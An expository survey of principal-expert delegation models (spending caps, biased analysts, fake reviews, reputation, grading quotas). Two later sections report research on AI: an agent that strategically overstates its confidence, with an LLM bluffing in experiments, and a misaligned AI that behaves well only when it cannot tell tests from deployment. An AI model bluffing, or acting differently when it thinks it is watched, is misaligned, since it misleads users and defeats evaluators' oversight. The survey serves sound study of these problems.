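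An expert may also decide several things at once. Suppose the engineer handles two bridges whose needs are unrelated, with the same bias on each. Kleiner shows that the treasurer can do better than capping each bridge separately if she lets him exceed the usual cap on one when he holds back on the other. He dislikes holding back, so his request for extra money on the first bridge becomes more believable. The permitted set then has a curved boundary instead of the square corner that separate caps would give it.

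### When she doesn't know how common each state is

The best cap depends on how often bridges need a lot of money, which a new treasurer may not know. *Random Cap* and *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) both assume that the treasurer knows the adviser's bias but not the distribution of the amounts bridges need. They judge each menu by how badly it could turn out.

He and colleagues assume that the principal knows only the range of possible states. They measure her *regret*, which is how much more she loses than she would have if she had known the state. Here she would have lost nothing, so her regret equals her loss.

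Under this standard a fixed cap is no better than full delegation. Any menu that lets spending vary with the need will normally include a sum that is exactly what the engineer wants for some bridge, and on that bridge she loses b². The exceptions do even worse, so no such menu can guarantee a loss below b². Her best fixed menu is therefore full freedom if the bias is at most half the range. If the bias is larger, her best menu is a single sum of £500,000, which has a worst-case loss of 1/4. The cap of £950,000 did better only because she knew that expensive bridges were as common as the rest.

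She can improve on this by choosing between menus at random. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 1/2, ten times the engineer's. At that bias, giving the expert full freedom and fixing the decision both have a worst-case regret of 1/4. The principal does better by fixing the decision at 1/4 with probability one third, and otherwise letting the expert choose anything between 1/2 and 1.

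| State | Regret if the action is 1/4 | Regret if he chooses from 1/2 to 1 | Expected regret of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

These are the worst states for the mixture, so its worst-case regret is 3/16, down from 1/4. Mixing helps because each menu does well in the states where the other does badly.

The best rule reduces it further, to about 0.166. It always allows a default action of 0.41 and never allows anything between 0.41 and 0.59. Above this gap, it may also allow an interval of actions, whose limits the principal draws at random. In the lowest state, the expert would like 0.5 and stays at the default only because the gap removes every action closer to 0.5. In their paper, He and colleagues compare this to firms that keep investment at a routine level until a project clears a hurdle, and then allow much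 larger sums. They also prove that the rule remains best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias.

Jia assumes that the principal also knows the average state, and that the bias is smaller than this average. The best rule is then an ordinary cap set at a random level, which the expert learns before he chooses. Jia measures the state by what the expert wants, so the bias has been added back to the figures here to put them in the treasurer's terms. With a bias of £250,000 and an average need of £500,000, the cap is £1 million half of the time, £500,000 about 7% of the time, and somewhere in between otherwise. The treasurer's expected loss is then at most 0.0540, compared with at most 0.0625 under the best fixed cap.

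The lottery helps because every fixed cap does badly under some distribution. If all bridges need £500,000, the engineer spends £750,000 under any cap that allows it. A lower cap would stop him, but it would do badly if many bridges needed little and a few needed £1 million. The lottery doesn't help when the treasurer knows the distribution, because the result of a random cap is then an average of the results of fixed caps and can't beat the best of them.

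Jia acknowledges that lotteries over spending limits are rare in practice, and they make little difference when the bias is small. With the engineer's original bias of £50,000 and an average need of £500,000, Jia's random cap improves the guarantee by about one part in 22,000. If the treasurer doesn't know the average either, He and colleagues' best rule improves the guarantee by less than one part in a hundred million. If she sets no limit, her loss is 0.0025 on every bridge, however common each level of need is. That is only slightly more than the 0.0023 she could achieve with the best cap if she knew the distribution was uniform.

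## A stock analyst who may be honest or may be paid to praise

Unlike the treasurer, who knew exactly what her engineer wanted, an investor reading a stock analyst's report usually doesn't know what the analyst wants. He may want her to value the share correctly, or his bank may be hoping for business from the company he covers. She does know that any bias is probably in the company's favour, because companies reward praise and not criticism. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, gives the example of Henry Blodget, an analyst who publicly rated shares in Excite@Home a long-term buy and privately called them "such a piece of crap". Regulators later fined him $4 million and barred him from the industry for life.

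*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) models a report from an analyst whose incentives the investor doesn't know. An aligned analyst wants the investor's valuation to match what the share is really worth. A misaligned one gains when she values it more highly but suffers if his advice turns out badly, so on balance he wants her to overvalue it by a fixed amount, b. As with the engineer, the report itself doesn't directly affect either party's payoff, and the investor is free to respond however she likes. The analyst reports only once, so he has no reputation to protect.

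### Why any doubt rules out full honesty

Suppose that shares are equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $100, that three analysts in four are aligned, and that the misaligned ones want her to overvalue each share by $10. Could the aligned analysts always lead her to the right valuation? If they could, some form of words would make her value a share at $60. A misaligned analyst with a $50 share would then use the same words. On average, the shares he and the aligned analysts described in this way would be worth

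0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $50 = $57.50,

so she would be wrong to value them at $60. With only one misaligned analyst in a thousand, the right figure would be $59.99, which is still not $60. Morgan and Stocken conclude that any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible.

The argument fails for very bad news. Even if a share is worthless, a misaligned analyst wants the investor to value it at $10, so he wouldn't send a report that would make her value it at $5. Only an aligned analyst would send that report, so she can believe it. Morgan and Stocken find that, under certain conditions, aligned analysts can credibly convey unfavourable information but never favourable.

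Blanes i Vidal explains that in their model, an aligned analyst can't convey his exact information if it exceeds the lowest possible value plus the misaligned analyst's bias, here a total of $10. Oddly, a larger bias leaves more room for credible bad news, because there are more low valuations that the misaligned analyst would never want. Blanes i Vidal objects that the range of credible bad news is very narrow in most real cases. It disappears if there is no lowest possible value, as with company earnings, which can be negative.

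### A cap on praise

A simpler version shows how much the investor can learn. With probability α, the analyst is aligned and reports the truth. Otherwise he is misaligned and wants the investor to value the share as highly as possible, whatever it is worth. The investor believes any report up to a cap, c, and treats every higher report as if it were c.

We can measure values in hundreds of dollars, so that they run from 0 to 1. The cap has to equal the average worth of the shares behind the reports it affects. Misaligned analysts send such reports with probability 1 − α, and their shares are worth ½ on average. Aligned analysts send them with probability α(1 − c), and those shares are worth (1 + c)/2 on average. Therefore

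c = [(1 − α)/2 + α(1 − c)(1 + c)/2] / [(1 − α) + α(1 − c)].

This simplifies to αc² − 2c + 1 = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1:

c = 1/(1 + √(1 − α)).

If three in four analysts are aligned, c is two thirds. The investor takes a report of $40 at face value and treats a report of $90 as $67.

She could not do better by committing to a different cap. Her expected squared error is [(1 − c)³ + (1 − α)c³]/3, and setting its derivative to zero gives the same c. At that cap, her loss is (1 − α)c²/3. If she believed every report, misaligned analysts would always report $100 and her loss would be (1 − α)/3. If she ignored all reports and valued every share at $50, her loss would be 0.0833.

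| Probability that he is aligned | Cap | Loss with the cap | Loss if she believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $50.13 | 0.0829 | 0.3300 |
| 0.25 | $53.59 | 0.0718 | 0.2500 |
| 0.50 | $58.58 | 0.0572 | 0.1667 |
| 0.75 | $66.67 | 0.0370 | 0.0833 |
| 0.90 | $75.97 | 0.0192 | 0.0333 |
| 0.99 | $90.91 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 |

With three aligned analysts in four, believing everything is exactly as bad as ignoring everything, and the cap more than halves the loss.

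In the first row, only one analyst in a hundred is aligned, but the investor can still fully believe a report of $20 because no misaligned analyst would send it. She will seldom see such a report, so her gain is positive but very small. In the opening illustration, advice from an expert who was aligned less than half the time was worthless, because a misaligned expert wanted to hurt the principal and would have sent low reports whenever they misled her. Here, a misaligned analyst only wants to push the valuation up, so the investor needs only an upper limit on the valuations she accepts, and the advice has some value at any positive α.

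### Why stronger praise deserves more suspicion

The investor values the stock the same whether the analyst reports $70 or $100. If every misaligned analyst reported $100, the investor would discount that figure heavily but believe a report of $95, so the analysts would all switch to $95. They would always have a reason to switch unless every report above the cap led to the same valuation. For that to happen, misaligned analysts must make the more extreme reports more often.

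| Report | Chance that the sender is misaligned | Average worth of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 17% | $67 |
| $80 | 44% | $67 |
| $90 | 58% | $67 |
| $100 | 67% | $67 |

If both were truthful, a report of $100 would be better news than a report of $70, but the $100 report is much less likely to be truthful, and the two effects cancel out.

Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2020) solve mathematically the same problem for online reviews in *Fake Reviews*. A product is good or bad, honest reviewers report what their experience suggests, and fake reviewers want readers to think it is good. In their example, three in four reviewers are honest and the cap is again two thirds. They prove that readers benefit from the reviews whenever there is any chance that a reviewer is honest, and benefit more as that chance rises.

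They also find that a review site can't help its readers by deleting extreme reviews or merging them with milder ones. Fake reviewers would adapt to the policy, and honest reviews would become less informative. Readers do best if they see every review and decide for themselves how much to discount it.

### Why ratings arise

Brokerages often publish ratings instead of exact valuations. Morgan and Stocken show that such ratings can arise in equilibrium in their model, even when no rule requires them.

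If aligned analysts can choose their words and want the investor's valuation to be as accurate as possible, the illustration has an equilibrium of this kind with two ratings. When three in four analysts are aligned, the aligned ones say "sell" if a share is worth less than $42 and "buy" if it is worth more. Misaligned analysts always say "buy". The investor values the share at $21 after a "sell" and $63 after a "buy". An aligned analyst is indifferent between the ratings when the share is worth $42, because that is equally far from both valuations, and nobody gains by departing from the pattern. About 68% of all reports say "buy", and more than a third of those come from misaligned analysts.

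With the ratings, the investor's loss is 0.0447, much lower than if she ignored the analysts but higher than the 0.0370 she would lose if aligned analysts gave exact figures and she capped them. Glazer and colleagues likewise find that several equilibria exist if honest reviewers can choose what to say, and that readers do best in the one where honest reviewers tell the truth. The investor has to lump the best shares together because an analyst may be paid to praise them. If she also can't tell a $10 share from a $40 one, that is because of the convention the analysts have settled on.

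### How investors respond to forecasts

Blanes i Vidal replaces the fixed range of values with earnings forecasts that can be arbitrarily good or bad. A biased analyst wants the investor to overestimate earnings by b, and an honest one reports the truth. If the investor gives a forecast a credibility of one half, her estimate is midway between the forecast and what a biased analyst must have seen to make it. A biased analyst then has to exaggerate by 2b to make her overestimate earnings by b. If the forecast's credibility is one fifth, he has to exaggerate by 5b.

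The better the analyst's news, the more he must exaggerate, because extremely good news is rare and she doubts it more, and beyond some point no exaggeration is enough. In the equilibrium where her valuation responds most to his information, it therefore rises more and more slowly as his forecast improves, then stops. Unlike in the simple illustration, she also discounts bad news a little, because he may be biased and the truth may be worse than he reports.

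Blanes i Vidal tested these predictions on a large database of forecasts. When analysts forecast earnings 10 cents above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it on average. When they forecast 10 cents below, earnings were 13 cents below. Share prices rose by 0.15% on the day of the good forecast and fell by 0.7% on the day of the bad one. Good forecasts from analysts who had usually been too optimistic didn't move the price, whereas the same forecasts from other analysts raised it by 0.27%.

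These figures fit the theory well, but they don't show why the forecasts were too high. Analysts who sincerely overrated the companies they followed could have made the same errors, and investors would have been right to discount their praise too.

### Two parties pulling in opposite directions

Some people may want a company to look bad, just as others may want it to look good. A rival might plant bad reviews, and a short seller, who profits when the share price falls, might spread bad news. *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) studies what readers should believe when two opposed parties may have tampered with the news.

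The paper's example is coverage of recent weather, which energy companies want to play down and climate activists want to emphasise. The climate crisis is either grave or not, and readers start with different beliefs about it. Each party can secretly spend resources to capture a news item. If neither succeeds, an honest journalist publishes real evidence. If one does, it can publish anything, true or not. Readers correctly anticipate how often each party succeeds, but they don't know who produced the item they are reading.

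An item's strength is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely an honest journalist is to publish it if the crisis is grave than if it isn't. Taken at face value, an item with a ratio of 4 turns even odds that the crisis is grave into odds of 4 to 1. In equilibrium, readers take an item at face value if its ratio is between a lower and an upper limit. They treat an item above the upper limit as if it were at that limit, and do the same for items below the lower limit.

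The upper limit follows from the same logic as the cap on praise. Suppose an item is honest with probability h, and the party that wants readers alarmed has captured it with probability r. An honest journalist publishes a particular story with frequency g if the crisis is grave and n if it isn't. The party publishes it with frequency t in either case. The ratio that readers should use is therefore

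(hg + rt)/(hn + rt).

The more often the party uses a story, the closer this ratio gets to 1 and the less persuasive the story becomes. So the party spreads its lies over all the alarming stories until each has the same ratio, λ. Rearranging gives rt(λ − 1) = h(g − λn). The frequencies t must add up to 1 over all the stories the party uses, so only one value of λ is possible. The lower limit follows in the same way from the other party's lies.

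Glazer and colleagues give a numerical example in which both the seller and its rivals plant reviews. Of every 21 reviews, 15 are honest, the seller has planted one, and rivals have planted five. The likelihood ratio can then be no higher than 4 and no lower than ½. A reader who starts at 50% that the product is good can end up anywhere between 33% and 80%. She is harder to move downwards because most of the fakes are negative. A more sceptical reader, who starts at 20%, can get no higher than 50%. The limits on the ratio are the same for both readers, so the seller and its rivals don't need to know what their audience already thinks.

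Opposite lies don't cancel out, as Alonso and Padró i Miquel stress. If the rivals' five reviews had been honest, the reader with even odds could have gone as high as 82%, with no lower limit. The reviews would have reduced her expected squared error 87% as much as completely honest reviews would. With the rivals' fakes, that figure drops to 45%. Their lies make bad reviews less believable, and by replacing honest reviews they make good ones slightly less believable too.

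Competition between the left and the right to influence an outlet need not balance its coverage either. If readers expect the left to capture most of an outlet's stories, they will discount its left-leaning news. The right then loses less when such news appears, so it has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Under what the authors call natural conditions, more effort by one party therefore reduces the other's. The same discounting can lead readers to choose outlets on their own side. A right-leaning reader learns most from news that could change her mind, and she can more readily believe left-leaning news from an outlet that the left is unlikely to have captured.

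The model also fits some evidence on slant. Alonso and Padró i Miquel cite a study by Budak, Goel and Rao, which found that about 25% of Fox News articles leaned right and 14% leaned left, while about 20% of New York Times articles leaned left and 10% leaned right. This mixture would appear if capture only sometimes succeeded, but also if journalists in the same newsroom disagreed, so it is weak evidence for the model.

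Dworczak and Smolin note that their rule for clipping the reports of a possible adversary has a similar form when there are only two states. The motives differ, though, because each party here always pushes in its own direction, even when that is towards the truth.

*Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) considers a panel of experts instead of a single report. A regulator asks several scientists whether to approve a drug, and some of them may be partisans who favour one answer whatever the evidence. She again limits how much any one opinion can count, and between the limits the impartial scientists can report exactly what they believe. But if partisans are common enough, every opinion ends up at one of the limits. Her best option is then to count the votes for and against, so a scientist with decisive evidence counts no more than one with weak evidence.

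### Would it help to know the motive?

In the illustration with the cap, learning the analyst's motive would reduce the investor's loss from 0.0370 to 0.0208, because she could believe every aligned analyst completely and ignore the others. Alonso and Padró i Miquel similarly find that news would be at least as informative if readers knew which items a party had captured. If a manipulator's reports never depended on the truth, no information is lost when readers learn to ignore them.

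A moderately biased expert's reports do depend partly on the truth. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) finds that in many cases both sides are better off if the expert's bias stays hidden. For example, suppose an analyst is equally likely to want the investor's valuation to be $30 too high or $30 too low. If the investor knows which, the analyst can convey nothing, because either bias is more than a quarter of the range. Her loss is then 0.0833.

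If the investor doesn't know which way the analyst is biased, he can usefully say "high" or "low", and she values the share at $66 or $34. An analyst with an upward bias says "low" only if the share is worth less than $20, and one with a downward bias says it for anything below $80. Her loss is 0.0577, which is lower than if she knew his bias, and the analyst is better off too. If she knew he wanted a high valuation, she couldn't take "high" as good news at all. She can learn something from it here because he might just as well have wanted a low one.

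## An adviser consulted again and again

Most advisers hope for repeat business, unlike the analyst who reports only once, and their clients usually learn eventually whether the advice was good. The client then has a record to judge by, but a dishonest adviser also has a reason to advise well until a lie would benefit him more.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed advice from an expert who is consulted more than once and is either a friend or an enemy. The principal can judge which only by what he does. He becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information, and at some point an enemy does better by exploiting that trust. Earlier models with a fixed last round had often failed to produce reputations, but Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt about what a player wants can be enough to produce them.

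### A small shipment, then a large one

A two-round example shows when an enemy tells the truth. In each round, smugglers bring a shipment of weapons through one of two equally likely border crossings, and an informant knows which. With probability 0.8 he is a friend and tells the truth. Otherwise he works for the smugglers and wants the border commander to lose as much as possible. The commander divides her patrols between the crossings, and her loss is the square of the share she sent to the wrong one, multiplied by the size of the shipment. After each shipment, she learns which crossing the smugglers used. The first shipment has size 1 and the second has size K.

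We start with the second shipment because it is the same problem as the two-state example with the cap. The informant's reputation, λ, is the probability she assigns to his being a friend. As before, if λ is above ½, she follows him with a share λ of her patrols and loses Kλ² when an enemy lies. If λ is ½ or less, she ignores him and loses K/4.

For the first shipment, let q be the overall probability that the adviser's report is true. She sends a share q to the crossing he names, so she loses q² if he lies and (1 − q)² if he doesn't. An enemy therefore gains q² − (1 − q)², or 2q − 1, by lying on the first shipment. But the lie exposes him, so she loses only K/4 on the second. If he tells the truth first, his reputation becomes 0.8/q by Bayes' rule, and he can make her lose K(0.8/q)² on the second shipment. Lying on the first shipment therefore means giving up K[(0.8/q)² − ¼] on the second.

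If enemies always told the truth the first time, q would be 1 and the informant's reputation would stay at 0.8. An enemy would then gain 1 and lose 0.39K by lying, so he prefers to tell the truth if K is above about 2.6. If enemies always lied, a true report would prove that the informant was a friend. An enemy would then gain 0.6 and lose 0.75K by lying, so he always lies if K is below 0.8. If K is between these two values, he lies just often enough to make the gain and the loss equal.

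| Size of the second shipment | How often an enemy lies the first time | Chance that the first report is true | Reputation after a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | Always | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 90% | 89% |
| 2 | 23% | 95% | 84% |
| 2.6 or more | Never | 100% | 80% |

If the second shipment is ten times as large as the first, the commander can safely send all her patrols to the crossing the adviser names the first time. But she doesn't learn whether he is a friend, because a friend and an enemy would both give her the same true report. The second time, she should still send only 80% of her patrols where he tells her. If he is an enemy, she then loses 6.4, instead of the 10 she would lose if she took his first success as proof that he is a friend and sent everyone.

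A low-stakes trial is therefore a poor test of whether to trust an expert when the stakes are high, at least if the expert can foresee the high stakes. The person taking the advice learns more when the stakes stay the same. With two equal shipments, enemies usually lie about the first, and her expected loss over both rounds is 0.21, compared with 0.32 if she didn't remember the first round.

An informant who is probably an enemy can still be useful if he expects to be consulted again. If he is a friend with probability 0.4, his advice would be worthless to her in a single consultation. But if she will consult him again about a shipment ten times as large, his first report is true about 73% of the time. An enemy can exploit her trust later only if she then believes he is a friend with probability above one half, so he tells the truth in his first report more often than not. He also has to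 lie sometimes, because if enemies always told the truth at first, a true report wouldn't make her trust him more.

### Records with honest mistakes in them

In Sobel's model a friend never makes mistakes, so the commander can be sure that an informant who named the wrong crossing is an enemy. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to experts whose information is unreliable, such as insiders and market gurus. An opportunist can then manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out, because any false announcement might have been an honest error.

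Suppose a friendly informant is right nine times in ten and an enemy is right half the time. If the informant starts with a reputation of 80%, one wrong report reduces it to 44%. It would fall to zero if friendly informants were never wrong. If his next report is right, his reputation rises to 59%.

The principal may also have her own experience to compare with the adviser's. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025), a learner chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs she doesn't know, alongside an expert who knows them. She sees his results but not his choices, and in each round she has time to learn from only one result, his or her own. She should pick the one from which she expects to learn more about which option is best. The paper also proposes ways for her to infer from experience when to stop trusting an expert who may be ineffective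 or compromised. But if a misaligned expert behaves exactly as an aligned one would until the stakes rise, no method that relies on his record can detect him before then.

### An honest expert who fears looking biased

Concern for his reputation can also lead an expert to lie, even when he wants exactly what the policy maker wants. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, mentions a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but is not soft on communism. If he argues for better relations, the policy maker may conclude that he is soft on communism and discount his advice on everything else. He cares about his reputation only because he wants her to listen to him later.

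In the model, closer relations are the right policy with probability one half. The analyst has evidence that is correct with a fixed probability, and he recommends for or against closer relations. A biased analyst always wants them. The policy maker then chooses how far to pursue closer relations, finds out whether they were right, and consults the analyst again on a new question.

Suppose the evidence is correct three times in four and half of all analysts are biased. Biased analysts always recommend closer relations, while honest ones do so only when their evidence supports it, so the recommendation itself suggests bias. When an analyst makes it, his reputation for honesty falls from 50% to 43% if he turns out to be right, and to 20% if he turns out to be wrong. If he recommends against closer relations, she knows he is honest, even if his advice turns out to be bad.

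An honest analyst whose evidence favours closer relations therefore has to choose between a better decision now and more influence later. In this example, Morris's formulas imply that the honest analyst tells the truth unless the second decision matters to him more than about 12 times as much as the first, provided a biased analyst cares equally about both. If his reputation starts at 80%, the threshold rises to about 34 times, because he has less to gain by proving that he is honest.

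Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first recommendation conveys no information. The more often honest analysts recommend against closer relations regardless of their evidence, the less the policy maker learns from that recommendation, and so the less harm each analyst does by making it. A biased analyst also has less reason to recommend closer relations, since the policy maker would hardly believe him and his reputation would suffer badly. In the end all analysts give the same advice, and none gains a reputation from it. This happens when the first decision is relatively unimportant, which is when the policy maker loses least from uninformative advice.

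A small decision followed by a large one made the enemy informant honest, but here it makes the honest analyst lie. The results differ because the enemy had no favourite crossing. He only wanted the commander to be wrong, so neither "north" nor "south" was suspicious in itself, and a friend could tell the truth without harming his reputation. An expert who might be biased in a known direction can harm his reputation by giving the advice a biased expert would give, even if it is correct.

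The policy maker might therefore do better if she couldn't remember the first round, for example because another official handled it. She would no longer push honest analysts into suppressing what they know. But Morris identifies two benefits she would lose: biased analysts sometimes restrain themselves to protect their reputations, and she learns something about who is biased. The gain can be larger or smaller than the loss. If the first decision matters more to her than the second, honest analysts can tell the truth in equilibrium, and she is better off remembering.

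*Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) finds that, in some circumstances, unbiased experts distort their advice in the opposite direction, taking unpopular positions to improve their reputations.

### An AI agent that reports its own confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that tells a user how likely it is to succeed at a task. She can delegate the task for a fee or do it herself, which takes more effort but always works. An honest agent reports its true confidence, high or low, while a strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees, which it earns even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. A more able agent finds more tasks easy.

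For example, suppose a new software feature is worth $100 to an engineer. Writing it herself costs her $40 in effort, and the agent charges $10. She does better by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and six tasks in ten are easy.

Honest reporting can't be sustained in the last round. If all agents reported honestly, the engineer would delegate whenever she heard "high confidence". A strategic agent with a hard task would then say "high", collect its $10 and lose nothing by failing, because there is no later business to protect. Honest reporting can't be sustained in the first round either. If the engineer believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so a bluff would not hurt the agent's reputation.

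In the last round she therefore has to assume that strategic agents always say "high". If a quarter of agents are honest, a "high" report comes from an easy task two times in three, and the chance of success is exactly 70%. Arghal and colleagues distinguish three ranges of reputation:

- In the range of *distrust*, the engineer never delegates, whatever the agent reports. In the example, this happens if the probability that the agent is honest is below 25%.
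- With *conditional trust*, she delegates if the agent reports high confidence. Here this requires a probability of honesty above 25%.
- *Blind trust* is the part of that range in which she may delegate even after a low report. It requires a very strong reputation for ability and some remaining doubt about honesty.

Blind trust can't arise if only six tasks in ten are easy, because the average chance of success is then only 66%. It becomes possible if nine in ten are easy and half of all agents are strategic. A strategic agent that gets the work whatever it reports has no reason to report carefully, so a "low" report may well come from an easy task. If nearly all agents were honest, a "low" report would almost always mean a hard task, so she would not delegate.

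The paper calls these ranges of the agent's reputation "trust regions", although in a clipping rule a trust region is a set of reports.

In the first round, a strategic agent has to consider how a failure would affect its reputation. If the engineer already knows that six tasks in ten are easy, she will still trust an agent after a failure when its reputation for honesty is above about 65%, even if she assumes that strategic agents always bluff. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation robust, and a strategic agent that has one bluffs on every hard task. Between 29% and 65% the reputation is fragile, meaning that she still trusts the agent after a success but not after a failure. A bluff then has a 70% chance of losing the agent its next fee, so it always bluffs if today's fee is worth more to it than 70% of the next one. If the reputation is just above 25%, she would stop trusting the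 agent after any delegated task, whether it succeeded or failed.

A more patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs only some of the time. At a reputation of 50%, it would bluff on 43% of hard tasks, just often enough to leave the engineer undecided about hiring it again after a failure. The rate rises with its reputation, because the more she trusts the agent, the more readily she blames a failure on bad luck.

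She also sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it. An agent can therefore hide its weaknesses by reporting low confidence, so that she does the work herself. Arghal and colleagues find that agents sometimes hide easy tasks in equilibrium, but only if the user thinks most agents are strategic.

They also put a language model in the strategic agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that it could not misreport out of ignorance. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, it reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts that it should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time. The model seems to have underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a "high" report, putting the chance at 68% on average when she was certain to.

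On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers just asked for its confidence, and by 19 points in the game. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were correct when the researchers just asked, compared with 74% in the game.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports they measured in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the model misreports would recover less than a third of this loss. Greater scepticism can't recover the rest, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need.

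### Testing the expert instead of waiting

The enemy informant behaved well the first time because he knew a larger shipment was coming. If he hadn't been able to tell the shipments apart, he couldn't have saved his lie for the larger one. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, use this idea to test an AI that may be misaligned. Before deciding whether to deploy the AI, the principal runs it on simulated tasks that look exactly like the real one and erases its memory after each.

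Each task offers a good action and a bad one. An aligned AI always takes the good one. A misaligned AI gets a payoff of 0 in a test or if it isn't deployed. Suppose that in deployment it gains 4 from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If it could recognise the tests, it would pass all of them and then take the bad action in deployment, so she would learn nothing from them.

Since it can't recognise them, it has to take the good action with the same probability, p, in every test and in deployment. If the principal deploys it only after it has passed N tests out of N, its expected payoff is

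pᴺ × [4(1 − p) − p] = pᴺ(4 − 5p).

If it always takes the bad action, it never gets deployed, and if it always takes the good action, it gets deployed but loses 1. Its best compromise, found by setting the derivative to zero, is p = 0.8 × N/(N + 1).

| Number of tests | How often it takes the good action | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that it passes and then does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
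| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 73% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

More tests make the AI behave better on each task, because it needs a longer run of good actions to reach deployment. But it never takes the good action more than 80% of the time, because above that rate deployment would have negative value for it. A long enough series of tests therefore almost certainly catches it, which Chen and colleagues call *screening*. The tests also have a *disciplining* effect, in that a misaligned AI that passes them still takes the good action most of the time.

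If the good action is valuable enough, the principal may prefer discipline to screening. Suppose she gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one, and one AI in five is misaligned. If she knew which AIs were aligned and deployed only those, her expected gain would be 0.80. She can do better by committing to a long series of tests with a pass mark just below 80%. A misaligned AI will then take the good action almost 80% of the time and will nearly always pass. Her expected gain from deploying it is about 0.6, which raises her overall expected gain to 0.92.

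This depends on her commitment to reject an AI that fails her tests. She would gladly deploy an AI that behaves well 80% of the time, even if it had failed them and she knew it was misaligned. If the AI expected her to deploy it anyway, it would have no reason to behave well. Screening doesn't require this commitment, because she already doesn't want to deploy an AI that takes the bad action too often, and a long clean record gives her good reason to trust an AI.

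The principal could draw the number of tests at random and let the AI keep its memory. If she chooses any number from 0 to 19 with equal probability, a misaligned AI may do best to take the bad action at once, and she catches it 19 times in 20. But she must be willing to deploy the AI untested if she draws zero. If she would refuse, the AI knows that its first task is a test. Chen and colleagues prove that if she cannot commit to a testing plan in advance, testing an AI that remembers its earlier tasks gains her nothing.

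Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which casts doubt on the assumption that they can't tell a test from the real task. Suspicion does little harm if a model is just as suspicious in deployment, since it then has the same reason to behave well there. The tests become less useful when its suspicions are accurate. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will still catch a misaligned AI, as long as everything it might see in deployment also appears regularly in tests.

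The principal may need many more tests, though, if the AI can recognize some of them. Suppose the AI from the table can tell that nine tests in ten are artificial, while the tenth looks just like the real task. It behaves perfectly in the artificial tests and takes chances only in the others. It then passes a series of 20 tests about 25% of the time, up from 0.4%, and the principal needs about 200 tests to bring its chance of passing them all below 1%.

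She must also be able to recognise the bad action in a test. Chen and colleagues give a mathematical proof as an example of work that is easy to check. They expect both grading and realistic simulation to be harder for tasks that involve long-term planning, which include some of the most valuable work an AI could do.

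## A teacher whose leniency is unknown

The border commander could judge her informant by his record, because she learned after each shipment which crossing the smugglers had used. A school can't check a teacher's grades this way, since only he has seen the students' work and the school never learns what grades they deserved. The school suspects that he is biased but doesn't know how. He may mark everyone up or everyone down, or he may fail too many students and also give too many As.

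However, he grades a whole class, so the school can control him in a way it couldn't if he made only one decision. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) shows that the school can fix in advance how many students get each grade and let him decide who gets which. Firms do the same when they set aside one bonus of $50,000 and one of $40,000 and ask a supervisor who should get each. A hospital could similarly fix how many patients an AI may treat.

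### What the school knows about him

The school knows how ability is distributed among students and what grade it would want for each level of ability. All it knows about the teacher is that his preferences belong to a certain set. It picks the grading rule with the highest worst-case payoff over the teachers in that set. It assumes the worst only about the teacher's preferences and still expects students' ability to follow the known distribution.

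In Frankel's main case, the set contains all preferences with *increasing differences*. Let U(a|θ) be the teacher's payoff from giving grade a to a student of ability θ. For any two grades a₂ > a₁ and any two abilities θ₂ > θ₁, he must have

U(a₂|θ₂) − U(a₁|θ₂) ≥ U(a₂|θ₁) − U(a₁|θ₁).

This condition means that raising a grade is worth at least as much to the teacher when the student is better. Lenient and harsh teachers both meet it, and so does one who would like to give nearly everybody a B. The teacher's payoff from the class is the sum of his payoffs from the individual students.

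A rule has the property Frankel calls *aligned delegation* if one way of following it is best for every teacher in the set and would also be best for a teacher who wanted exactly what the school wants. The school then doesn't need to know which teacher it has. If there were only one student, such a rule would have to ignore the teacher completely, because a lenient teacher and a harsh one would use any freedom differently.

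### Why a fixed list removes leniency

Suppose two students deserve 40 and 70 marks out of 100, and the teacher wants to give each 30 more. He would award 70 and 100 if left alone, but the school tells him to give one student 33 and the other 67.

| | Lenient teacher's loss | Unbiased teacher's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better student gets 67 | 2,458 | 58 |
| Better student gets 33 | 4,498 | 2,098 |

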